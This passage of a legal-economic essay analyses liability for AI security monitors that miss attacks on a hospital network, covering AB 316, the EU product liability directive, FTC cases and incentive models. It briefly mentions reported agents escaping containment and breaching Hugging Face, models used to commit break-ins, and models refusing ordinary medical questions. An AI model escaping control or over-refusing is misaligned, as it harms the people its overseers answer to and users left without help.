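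Neither suit had produced a reported ruling by early December 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Such a warning can help a company answer investors who later complain that it hid a risk, but it does little for a victim except provide evidence that the company had thought about the danger.

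### California's AB 316

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI alleged to have caused harm cannot argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm", according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). So a company cannot treat its model as an independent wrongdoer, the way the railroad in *Watson* could treat a man who deliberately started a fire.

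AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm on its own, but it does not create a duty or presume that they were careless. A defendant can still argue that its AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. OpenAI, for example, could not argue that its agents had acted on their own, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to escape. These two arguments can sound very similar, and courts will have to decide how to tell them apart.

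AB 316 makes little difference to the hospital's claim over a missed attack. In the outside-attack version, the model that did the damage was not the developer's. In the own-model version, criminals gave the instructions, so the developer would blame them rather than the model. The law would matter more if the monitor itself locked a doctor out of a patient's record, because the developer could not argue that the monitor had made its own decision. But the law also covers those who use AI, so if the patient sued the hospital, the hospital could not blame the monitor's autonomy either.

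### Dividing the loss

Several parties may have caused the same loss. Suppose a jury puts 50% of the blame for the $40 million loss on the hospital for leaving old machines unprotected, 30% on the developer and 20% on an attacker nobody can find. If each party pays only its own share, the developer owes $12 million. If the developer also has to cover the attacker's share, it owes $20 million.

Depending on the state, the hospital may recover nothing. In Georgia, a claimant can recover only if it bears less than 50% of the blame. In Virginia and a few other states, a claimant that was careless at all usually loses a negligence case.

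| Rule | Developer pays | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays its own share | $12 million | $28 million |
| Hospital and developer split the attacker's share in proportion to their blame | $15 million | $25 million |
| Developer covers the attacker's share | $20 million | $20 million |
| Claimant with 50% of the blame recovers nothing | $0 | $40 million |

These figures apply only if the hospital gets past the liability cap in its contract. A $500,000 cap would limit the hospital's recovery to that amount whether the figure was $12 million or $20 million.

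The Restatement (Third) of Torts supports making the developer cover the attacker's share. Under its rules on dividing liability, a party that fails to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm is responsible for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Without this rule, the hospital would lose part of its compensation because of the criminals it had paid the developer to detect. But this hospital was also supposed to protect itself, and it was more careless than the developer. When both were careless, splitting the attacker's share between them in proportion to their fault seems fairer, and the developer would then pay $15 million.

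The choice of rule matters more when a jury blames the attacker for most of the harm. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California case about an assault outside a bar, the jury put 75% of the blame on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim. If a jury in the hospital case put 75% on the attacker, 20% on the developer and 5% on the hospital, the developer would owe $8 million for its own share, but $38 million if it also had to cover the attacker's.

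The percentages could also depend on whose model the criminals used. If they used the developer's own model, a jury might raise its share from 30% to 45% because it had also ignored their account, and reduce the hospital's to 35%. The developer would then owe $18 million for its own share, or $26 million if it also had to cover the attacker's. Dividing blame this way lets a court treat a developer more strictly for harm done with its own model than for an outside attack, without a special rule for companies that sell both products.

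An injured patient is in a better position than the hospital because she did nothing wrong. In California, if the hospital and the developer were both liable, she could collect all of her medical costs and lost wages from either one. For pain and suffering, each would pay only its own share. The EU's new product liability directive is more generous to her, since a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

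### Whether the developer should have to prove its innocence

The hospital normally has to prove causation, but courts sometimes shift that burden to the defendant when the defendant's carelessness has destroyed the evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no warning sign, which California required when there was no lifeguard. Nobody saw how they died. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

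A monitor also both guards against harm and records what happened. If the developer carelessly let it stop recording, the hospital may be unable to show what a working monitor would have detected. The reasoning in *Haft* fits this situation, but a court might not extend it to a company's financial loss because *Haft* involved a breach of a safety statute and two deaths.

Moving the burden of proof changes the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. In the first example, care had exactly a 50% chance of preventing the loss, so the hospital loses if it has to prove causation, and the developer loses if it has to disprove causation. If the developer can show a 60% chance that even a well-run monitor would have missed the attack, it wins under either rule.

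Supplying both the model and the monitor does not justify moving the burden in every case. A company that sells only monitors has just as much control over the monitor's records. In an outside attack, the developer's records of how customers use its model would contain nothing about the intruders. A blanket rule might also encourage developers to move their monitor businesses into separate companies, which would not make hospitals safer.

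A narrower rule is easier to defend. The developer should have to prove that the criminals did not use its model if the hospital has some evidence that they did and the developer failed to keep records that would settle the question. Without those records, a hospital often cannot find out whose model the criminals used. If the records exist, US courts can order the developer to hand over the relevant ones before trial, so there is less reason to depart from the usual rule that the hospital must prove its case.

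## When a safety product that misses some threats is defective

Complete records may show exactly how the criminals got past the monitor without showing that anything was wrong with it. Unlike a smoke alarm that stays silent in a burning kitchen, which is almost certainly broken, a monitor that misses an attack may be working just as its designers intended. This matters most to an injured patient who sues under strict product liability, because she has to prove that the monitor was defective.

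### Two settings of one monitor

Suppose the hospital group's network carries 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 100 are malicious. A session is one continuous period of use by a person or a program. The developer can run the monitor on a standard setting or a more sensitive one.

| | Standard setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 95% | 99% |
| False alarm rate | 0.5% | 3% |
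| Malicious sessions missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | About 5,000 | About 30,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 54 | 1 in 304 |

The sensitive setting catches four more malicious sessions but raises about 25,000 more false alarms, or about 6,250 for each extra catch. If checking an alarm costs $50, each extra catch costs about $312,500. That is worth paying only if more than about one in 128 of the extra sessions caught would otherwise have led to a $40 million loss.

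The sensitive setting could even protect the hospital less. Suppose the staff can check only 10,000 alarms a month. On the standard setting, they check every alarm and find all 95 malicious sessions it flagged. On the sensitive setting, they can check only a third of the alarms and, if they pick at random, find about 33 malicious sessions. Ranking the alarms by seriousness would help only if the ranking is accurate.

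A single missed attack is weak evidence that a monitor is badly made. Suppose one monitor in ten is badly made and misses 30% of attacks, while the other nine each miss 5%. If 1,000 attacks are spread evenly among them, the bad monitor misses 30 and the sound ones miss 45 in total. A monitor that misses an attack then has a 30 in 75, or 40%, chance of being the bad one. A plaintiff who has to show a chance above 50% would lose on that evidence alone. If the same monitor missed two unrelated attacks, the chance would rise to 80%.

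### Tests of defect in the United States

US law distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A copy of the monitor with a corrupted file would have a manufacturing defect, but a dispute over the monitor's settings is about design. States differ in how strict they are, and courts no longer rule out treating software as a product, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026).

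Many courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. A patient harmed by a missed attack would cite the sensitive setting as that alternative, while a patient harmed because the monitor locked her doctor out of her record would cite the standard one. If each argument were enough by itself, the developer would be liable whichever setting it chose, so a court has to weigh all the harm that each setting causes and prevents.

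A patient would have a better case if she could identify a design that improved both rates. Suppose a slower model rechecks every alarm from the sensitive setting, keeping 98% of the real ones and discarding 90% of the false ones. The monitor would then catch 97 malicious sessions with about 3,000 false alarms, which beats the standard setting on both counts. The developer would have to justify leaving out the recheck, perhaps by pointing to its cost or the delay it adds.

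Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. California uses both tests, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) its Supreme Court reserved the expectations test for cases that users can judge from everyday experience. Few people know whether a monitor should catch 95% or 99% of attacks, so the standard setting would rarely fail this test because of a miss. The sensitive setting is more likely to fail it, because doctors know how often a computer system should interrupt them. If the monitor blocks everything it flags, a doctor who opens 50 records a day, each in a separate session, would lose access about once every four days on the standard setting but more than once a day on the sensitive one.

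A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker does not warn of a danger. The hospital would learn nothing new from a notice that the monitor "may not detect all threats". A useful warning for the standard setting would give the miss rate for each type of attack, since an average of about 5% could mean 1% for each of 90 common attacks and 40% for each of ten unusual ones. For the sensitive setting, it would give the expected number of alarms, about 1,000 a day. The claimant would still have to show that a better warning would have changed what the hospital did, for instance by leading it to keep its night staff.

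Many states also have a malfunction doctrine, under which a jury may infer a defect from a product's obvious failure even if nobody can identify the fault. Ramakrishnan's proposed rule for negligence is similar. It would let some claimants reach a jury without further proof of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer. He argues that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many people who understand the most advanced models used to work for a developer or depend on one for access.

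Ramakrishnan suggests that the rule could cover behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people, as well as behaviour that resembles a crime. Overlooking an intruder is not a crime, so a claim over a missed attack would have to show that the miss violated such an expectation. An ordinary miss on the standard setting would not qualify, nor would one false alarm among 30,000 on the sensitive setting. But suppose the developer's documentation lists a type of attack that a sound monitor misses only once in 1,000 times. If one monitor in ten is badly made and misses 30% of these attacks, a monitor that misses one has a 97% chance of being badly made. Shutting a whole emergency department out of its records for hours would also violate a clear expectation on either setting.

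In the own-model version of the hospital case, the doctrine would help a claim about the model more than a claim about the monitor, because the model carried out the break-in. The doctrine could also cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence covers models that escape while a developer is using them internally, but product liability does not.

### The European directive

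The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software and AI systems, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, as corrected by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, but an update that substantially modifies a safety monitor can bring it under the new rules.

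The directive covers free products that a company supplies in the course of business, but not open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. It would probably cover a free monitor supplied to paying customers, but OpenAI's free classifier is again a harder case.

The directive covers software that a customer uses over the internet, but not services as such. The European Law Institute suggests asking who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who supplies its input and who checks its output. A monitor that the hospital's own staff operate would therefore be a product. Having the developer's analysts watch the network for the hospital looks more like a service, but the developer might still be liable as the manufacturer of the software they use. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet settled this point.

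Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must take into account "any failure of the product to fulfil that purpose". The drafters gave a smoke alarm as an example. A missed attack is therefore evidence of a defect, but courts must consider it alongside other circumstances. The existence of a better competing product does not by itself prove a defect, so a patient could not win merely by showing that another company's monitor rechecked its alarms.

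The institute stresses that a product need not be absolutely safe. Its closest example to a missed attack is a hospital AI system that wrongly classifies a patient's tissue as cancer-free. National courts will have to decide whether the public can expect such a system never to make a mistake. Lawyers disagree about whether the directive allows courts to weigh a product's risks against its benefits, so courts may not be free to compare one extra catch with 6,250 false alarms.

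Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table assumes that a defect in the monitor caused each loss.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury from delayed treatment | Yes |
| A patient's medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Damage to a doctor's own laptop, used at home and at work | Yes, but not the loss of work data on it |
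| Theft of a patient's records | No, though data protection law may provide compensation |
| Damage to the hospital company's servers | No |
| The hospital company's lost revenue | No |

The hospital company therefore could not use the directive to recover its own $40 million loss. It might take over an injured patient's claim after compensating her, if national law or a contract allows this. If $2 million of its loss went to such compensation, it could recover at most that amount this way. To recover the rest, it would need a claim in contract or under other national law.

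A patient's position is much stronger. A contract cannot reduce what the developer owes her. Nor can the criminals' part in the attack, and the drafters specifically mentioned people who exploit security flaws. Her own carelessness can reduce her compensation, but the hospital's normally would not, because she isn't responsible for how it runs its network. National law cannot cap her compensation.

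The developer has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. A developer that can still update its monitor remains in control of it, so research published in March could undermine the defence for an attack missed in June. A developer that had measured a 5% miss rate could hardly claim that the misses were undiscoverable, though it could still argue that 5% was not a defect. EU countries can withdraw the defence for particular categories of product.

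Under the directive, manufacturers can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after they released the product, but not if the defect comes from a missing update that was needed to keep the product safe and was within their control. The directive sets no deadline like the 90 days in the Solarium bill. If the developer supplied an update and the hospital failed to install it, the developer could argue that installation was outside its control, unless the developer itself runs and updates the monitor.

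To obtain evidence from the developer, the patient must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the monitor's test results, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

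Under the directive's version of the malfunction doctrine, courts presume a product is defective when an "obvious malfunction" causes the damage. The institute observes that to apply this presumption, a court needs some idea of what the product should never do, so it would be little help when a product misses a single attack. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### How well safeguards perform in tests

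Under either system, a court would want to know how well good monitors normally perform. Most published measurements are of content filters, whose task is easier than searching a hospital network for intruders.

Anthropic has published both rates for one of its built-in safeguards. In early 2025 it reported that the safeguard cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attempts to get prohibited answers from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the safeguard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. These figures are close to those for the monitor's standard setting, but Anthropic ran the test itself, and generated attempts may differ from those of determined attackers.

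Comparing products from different companies is harder. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in South-East Asian languages and cultures, included commercial filters from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Lakera. Microsoft's filter rates content from 0 to 7, Google's from 0 to 3, and Lakera's in five categories, while OpenAI's gives a continuous score between 0 and 1. The researchers had to convert these to one scale. When a filter gives scores, its catch rate depends on the score at which the customer chooses to block content, so it has no single catch rate.

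Tests of research models show that a single score can be misleading. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested filters that handle several kinds of media, scoring them on safety, usefulness and reliability. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, scored 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for usefulness, because it wrongly flagged a large share of harmless requests. OmniGuard-7B had the best overall score of the purpose-built filters, 86.0, but scored only 67.1 for safety. An expert for either side could make the same filter look good or bad by choosing which score to emphasise.

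*Safety-Flag* (2026) compared four purpose-built filters with general-purpose models acting as moderators. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged about 33% of harmless items on average. All four filters did better, but they could miss more harmful content outside their documented categories. At a 33% rate, the hospital would get about 330,000 false alarms a month, though test items may be harder to judge than ordinary network traffic.

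A monitor's seller may not publish both rates. To measure the catch rate, the developer or an independent tester has to plant known attacks and count how many the monitor finds, because live traffic does not show which attacks it missed. The most useful test for a hospital would use a copy of its own network, with the settings it plans to use.

### Overstated claims about performance

A seller that advertises a figure has to be able to support it. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of falsely advertising the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado had claimed more than 98% accuracy for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. The commission alleged that Workado had marketed the tool for ordinary writing, but that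 its model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic text effectively.

The FTC later finalized its order against Workado. The company may not make claims about how well its AI-detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and report on its compliance. The commission did not mention refunds in its announcement.

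Even a true accuracy figure can mislead a buyer when attacks are rare. On the hospital's network, 999,900 of the 1,000,000 sessions are harmless, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. The standard setting would be 99.5% accurate and the sensitive one 97%. Because the monitor that catches nothing would score highest, a buyer should ask for the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately.

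An earlier FTC case involved much the same choice as the one between the monitor's two settings. Evolv sells AI-powered weapons scanners, which more than 800 schools in 40 states had installed, Government Technology reported. In 2022, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing, and officials then increased the sensitivity, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 but said the setting would still miss some knives, raise more false alarms and might require more staff, according to the FTC.

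The commission's complaint was about what Evolv had told schools, so the commission did not have to prove that the scanners were defective. Under the settlement proposed in November 2024, Evolv had to stop misrepresenting how well its products detect weapons and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected to one part of the order but supported the complaint, noting that the case also protected the children whose safety depended partly on the scanners. A similar order against the monitor's developer could let the hospital cancel its $500,000-a-year contract, but cancelling would not recover the hospital's $40 million loss.

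The hospital could not sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. It could sue for misrepresentation if it had relied on a false catch rate when it bought the monitor. It might also claim breach of warranty, though a contract that supplied the monitor "as is" could defeat that claim. Proving the rate was false would be much easier if the developer had to keep its test results, as Workado now must.

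The FTC's orders against Workado and Evolv restrict what those companies can claim but do not require them to publish a catch rate. A cautious developer could respond by publishing no figures, which would leave the hospital knowing even less. A developer could also mislead the hospital with true figures, by advertising "up to 99% detection" and "as few as 0.5% false alarms" when no single setting achieves both. In Europe, such advertising could help an injured patient prove a defect, because courts consider how a manufacturer presented its product when deciding how much safety people could expect.

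## Whether liability would reduce harm

The economic argument for liability is that the prospect of paying damages would lead developers to prevent some attacks. This doesn't justify every measure that prevents harm. For example, a hospital could keep out every intruder by disconnecting all its computers, but its patients would be worse off.

### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbour. He compared the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under his formula, leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites the formula in discussing AI developers but notes that scholars debate it. Juries rarely do the arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction,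 they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the drop in probability. Suppose the hospital has a 2% chance each year of suffering the $40 million attack, and a better monitor would cut this to 1% for an extra $300,000 a year. It would prevent an average of $400,000 in losses a year, so it is worth buying. A developer could not excuse leaving it out by showing that its competitors do the same. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that once radio receivers were available, tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings, regardless of industry custom.

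If the developer's liability is capped at $500,000, the better monitor saves it only $5,000 a year in expected damages, so it will not spend $300,000 on the monitor unless someone pays it to. The cap would have to exceed $30 million for liability alone to make the better monitor worthwhile for the developer.

The hospital could pay for the improvement instead. It bears $39.5 million of the loss, so the better monitor is worth $395,000 more a year to it, and the developer needs $295,000 more a year to supply it. Any extra annual payment between those amounts would leave both better off. But the hospital would first have to know which monitor was better, and its patients would have no part in the negotiation.

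### Precautions the hospital can take more cheaply

The economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law supports placing liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the least cost, often called the cheapest cost avoider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to AI but adds that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that isn't liable will tend to invest too little in prevention.

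The hospital is one of those parties. Suppose it could patch its old machines for $50,000 a year, which would cut the chance of the attack from 2% to 1.2% and save $320,000 in expected losses. The table combines patching with the better monitor. The total is the cost of the precautions plus the remaining expected loss.

| Precautions | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
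| Neither | 2% | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Better monitor | 1% | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Patching | 1.2% | $480,000 | $530,000 |
| Both, if they work independently | 0.6% | $240,000 | $590,000 |
| Both, if they stop different attacks | 0.2% | $80,000 | $430,000 |

If patching and the monitor work independently, patching prevents some of the attacks that the monitor would otherwise catch. Once the hospital has patched, the monitor saves only $240,000, which is less than its $300,000 cost. A court that looked at the monitor alone would call the developer careless for leaving out a precaution that a well-run hospital did not need. If the two measures stop different attacks, both are worth having.

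Full compensation would remove the hospital's financial reason to patch, because the hospital would be spending $50,000 to save the developer $320,000. Its managers would still care about their patients and their jobs, but a hospital short of money might well put off patching. The $500,000 cap weakens the developer's incentive but leaves the hospital with nearly all of its own.

Comparative fault, under which a careless claimant loses part of its compensation, can give both sides a reason to act. Suppose a jury would put 15% of the blame on a hospital that had not patched, but the developer would pay in full if the hospital had patched. The unpatched hospital would expect to bear $120,000 a year, so it would spend $50,000 on patching. The developer would still bear 85% of the loss, and supplying the $300,000 monitor would reduce its liability by $340,000 a year. Any share above 6.25% would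 be enough to make the hospital patch. If a state denies careless claimants any compensation, the hospital has an even stronger reason to patch, but a developer that expects its customers to be careless has less reason to act.

The incentives depend on juries dividing the blame sensibly. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as lost data. Participants first divided the blame among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some blame to the AI. After learning that an AI cannot legally be at fault, they had to divide the blame again among the other three.

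When a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the share is calculated. A hospital might therefore lose more of its compensation than its own carelessness justified. But none of the scenarios involved a business suing over a missed attack, and real jurors would hear evidence and argument. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect full compensation from any party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care.

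### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer would pay for every attack its monitor missed. The ordinary monitor would cost it $800,000 a year in expected damages. The better one would cost it $700,000 a year, with $400,000 in expected damages and an extra $300,000 to run it. Under negligence, if courts required the better monitor, a developer that supplied it would spend the extra $300,000 and owe no damages. The developer would therefore supply the hospital with the better monitor under either rule, but under strict liability it would also pay the $400,000 a year in damages and add that to the price.

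Strict liability works better than negligence when a court cannot tell what precautions the developer could have taken. Suppose the developer's engineers know of a $100,000 change that would reduce the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%, but no outside expert would think of it. The developer would make the change under strict liability, because it would save $200,000 in expected damages, but under a negligence rule it could skip the change without being found negligent.

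The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that, under negligence law, the developer of a powerful model could escape liability for behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court could name no precaution the developer should have taken. Courts in negligence cases usually consider whether someone took enough care in an activity, and seldom whether they should have engaged in it at all. For example, hardly any court would call a lorry driver careless for taking a longer route for the view, even though the extra driving adds to the danger on the road. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* sets out Weil's case for treating the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

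Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. Courts have held that drug companies have a duty not to sell a drug they know is too harmful for anyone to use. He doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who said its model's behaviour was impossible to predict, and he found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence against a claim over dangerously misaligned behaviour.

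His main objection to strict liability is that developers would bear all the harm from their models but receive only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Making the developer pay for that theft would discourage it from offering the model to everyone else. The developer would also have a reason to make the model refuse questions about, say, safe doses of a common medicine. A hospital investigating an intrusion could get the same refusals that Hugging Face got in July.

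Weil would subsidize developers for benefits they cannot charge for. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not make a model any more likely to answer a particular risky question, and that a subsidy for each useful capability would be very hard to run. This objection seems right for everyday misuse but less persuasive for a capability with few lawful uses, where there is less benefit to lose.

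In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Duke law professor Porcaro argues that advanced models pose a risk to computer systems that no safeguard can fully remove, just as careful blasting can still throw debris in unexpected directions. He says strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care requires in a field that changes so quickly. He would make the company hosting a model and the person using it each liable for the whole loss.

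Porcaro concedes that courts have usually applied this strict liability doctrine to risks of injury and property damage, not financial loss or data theft, so the hospital probably could not use it to recover most of its $40 million. Courts also generally impose it on people who use a dangerous thing, and seldom on those who sell one. In the July incident, OpenAI was running the models itself with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is much more like blasting than renting a model to a customer is. The doctrine fits monitors worst of all, because a monitor that misses an attack did not create the danger.

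Strict liability could also make patients pay twice for protection. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance, yet would also pay for the companies' liability insurance through higher prices. Even if strict liability made AI somewhat safer, the gain might be worth less than the extra insurance cost.

### Two formal models

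*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares making the developer liable with making the user liable. In its model, the user is an expert, such as a doctor, who can consult an AI system before choosing between a safe option and a risky one. The system's advice is either correct or random. The expert can pay to check it, though the check may miss an error, and the developer can pay to make the system more accurate. Customers can't see how much the developer spends on accuracy. If the advice leads the expert to choose wrongly, a third party, such as a patient, is harmed.

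Making the expert liable creates the right incentives to check the system's advice and choose sensibly, but removes the developer's reason to improve the system. Making the developer liable restores that reason but weakens the expert's incentive to check. De Chiara and colleagues find that the expert should be liable only when checking is essential and liability would make the expert do it. Once the technology is accurate enough that its advice doesn't need checking, the developer should be liable.

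They also consider making the developer liable only if the expert had properly checked the advice. Under this rule, there are few situations in which the expert should bear the liability, but a court needs evidence that the check took place. A monitor could supply some of that evidence by recording which alarms the hospital's staff opened and what they did next. The model doesn't include criminals who adapt to the defences, and some of its results complicate any simple rule. For instance, the developer may invest less in accuracy when people get better at checking.

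*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a longer supply chain, similar to one where a hospital buys its monitor from a security company that uses a developer's model. One developer supplies several competing firms. The developer and the firms can all pay for safety training, but only the firms bear the cost of accidents. Each firm negotiates a fee with the developer, which can charge more for a safer model.

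Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may spend too little, because its fees do not fully reflect how much its spending helps everyone else. When the developer spends more, the firms cut back, but total safety spending never falls. Minimum standards and larger fines for accidents both increase that total, though a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. An extension of the model that makes the developer liable gives similar results.

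Tsoy's model suggests that competition among security companies will not by itself get developers to make their AI models safe enough. But it assumes firms are alike and enforcement is perfect, and it covers only modest errors that more training data can reduce. It therefore offers little guidance about attacks on the scale of a whole hospital system.

### Losses larger than the developer's assets

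A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to worry about damages beyond that point. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this argument, which is Shavell's, to start-ups that sell automated legal help to thousands of people. It would also apply to a small security company with $10 million in assets. Even without a cap on its liability, the company would save only $100,000 a year in expected damages by using the better monitor, so it would not spend $300,000 on that monitor. A leading developer could pay one hospital $40 million, but if the same attack got past its monitor at 200 hospitals, it would owe $8 billion.

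In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion can choose among three levels of safety, and a catastrophe would cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows the yearly costs based on his figures, with his probabilities treated as annual.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total under strict liability | Total including all the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
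| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer more reason to be careful, because a developer that takes enough care may owe nothing. On these figures he is right about the advanced programme, because if courts accepted it as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on it to avoid an expected cost of $60 million.

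A negligence rule would not lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme, however. If courts required that programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, while choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy would cost it only $60 million. Setting the right standard would therefore produce less safety than requiring only the advanced programme. The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a company more reckless, since a developer that already expects to lose everything risks little more by rushing to release another product.

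Weil proposes punitive damages to address harms too large to insure. Courts would have to award them over smaller accidents that the developer could still pay for, and judge how much worse those accidents might have been. This would be easier to judge after the escape of OpenAI's test agents than after an ordinary missed attack. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) instead proposes making the developer alone strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with a limit on how much it owes.

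### Whether liability would drive safety products away

The strongest objection to liability for safety products is that developers could respond by withdrawing them. Suppose the developer sells the ordinary monitor for $500,000 a year, and the monitor cuts the chance of the attack from 4% to 2%. Strict liability for every missed attack would add $800,000 a year to the developer's costs. In principle the hospital could pay $1.3 million for a monitor that came with full compensation and be no worse off. But a hospital that already has insurance may refuse, and a developer that gives its monitor away, as Anthropic does, has no price to raise. If the developer withdrew the monitor, the hospital's expected losses would double to $1.6 million.

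In the 1980s, manufacturers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford liability insurance, or sometimes could not get it at all, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ramakrishnan thinks liability likely drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. He cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reported that after Congress shielded vaccine makers, research flourished and several new vaccines won approval. This is good evidence that liability can reduce the supply of a useful product, but it does not show how many injuries the lawsuits prevented.

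Cars provide some evidence in favour of liability. In 2016 Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that private lawyers had directly helped to start recalls by investigating dangerous vehicles for their clients. Ramakrishnan also points to studies suggesting that companies fear the bad publicity from a lawsuit more than the damages. But unlike a car crash, which is easy to see, a missed intrusion may stay hidden for months.

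The record of cyber insurance is more discouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers mostly helped companies limit their legal exposure without making them much more secure. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details and based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. Lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes kept information about failed safeguards out of the records in case of a lawsuit. AI liability could produce the same results, although a developer that could pay its own damages would have a more direct interest in preventing harm.

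One answer to the withdrawal problem is to make the developer liable for harm done with its model and to count the monitor as part of the care it has taken. Suppose criminals use the developer's own model in a quarter of the attacks, and the developer must pay for those. For each hospital, its expected damages would be $400,000 a year without the monitor and $200,000 with it, so withdrawing the monitor would cost the developer an extra $200,000 a year.

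Courts could fit this approach into negligence law. *Operational Agency* treats the strength of a developer's safeguards and human oversight as evidence of whether it took reasonable care, so a missing safeguard should count against the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who dies by suicide after a developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected the person's distress, and argues that the law should not rule out a claim against the developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that when a user breaks through a developer's safeguards, the developer should be able to blame the user only if those safeguards were strong.

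A monitor should count as care only to the extent that it works. Otherwise, developers would install a cheap one for use in court. This approach also doesn't deal with outside attacks, which make up the other three quarters in the example. For those attacks, the developer is in the same position as any other security company, and it would be odd to excuse a badly run monitor because its seller also makes models. Liability for carelessness, with a cap that the hospital knowingly accepted, would be less likely to make the developer stop offering the monitor than strict liability for every miss.

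### Research into risks

Liability may also discourage developers from studying the dangers of their own models. Like monitoring, testing a model before release creates evidence. Ramakrishnan worries about these tests because the results can help victims prove causation and can support punitive damages if the developer ignored them. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test. He worries more about AI because most of the people and information needed to understand its risks are inside the companies.

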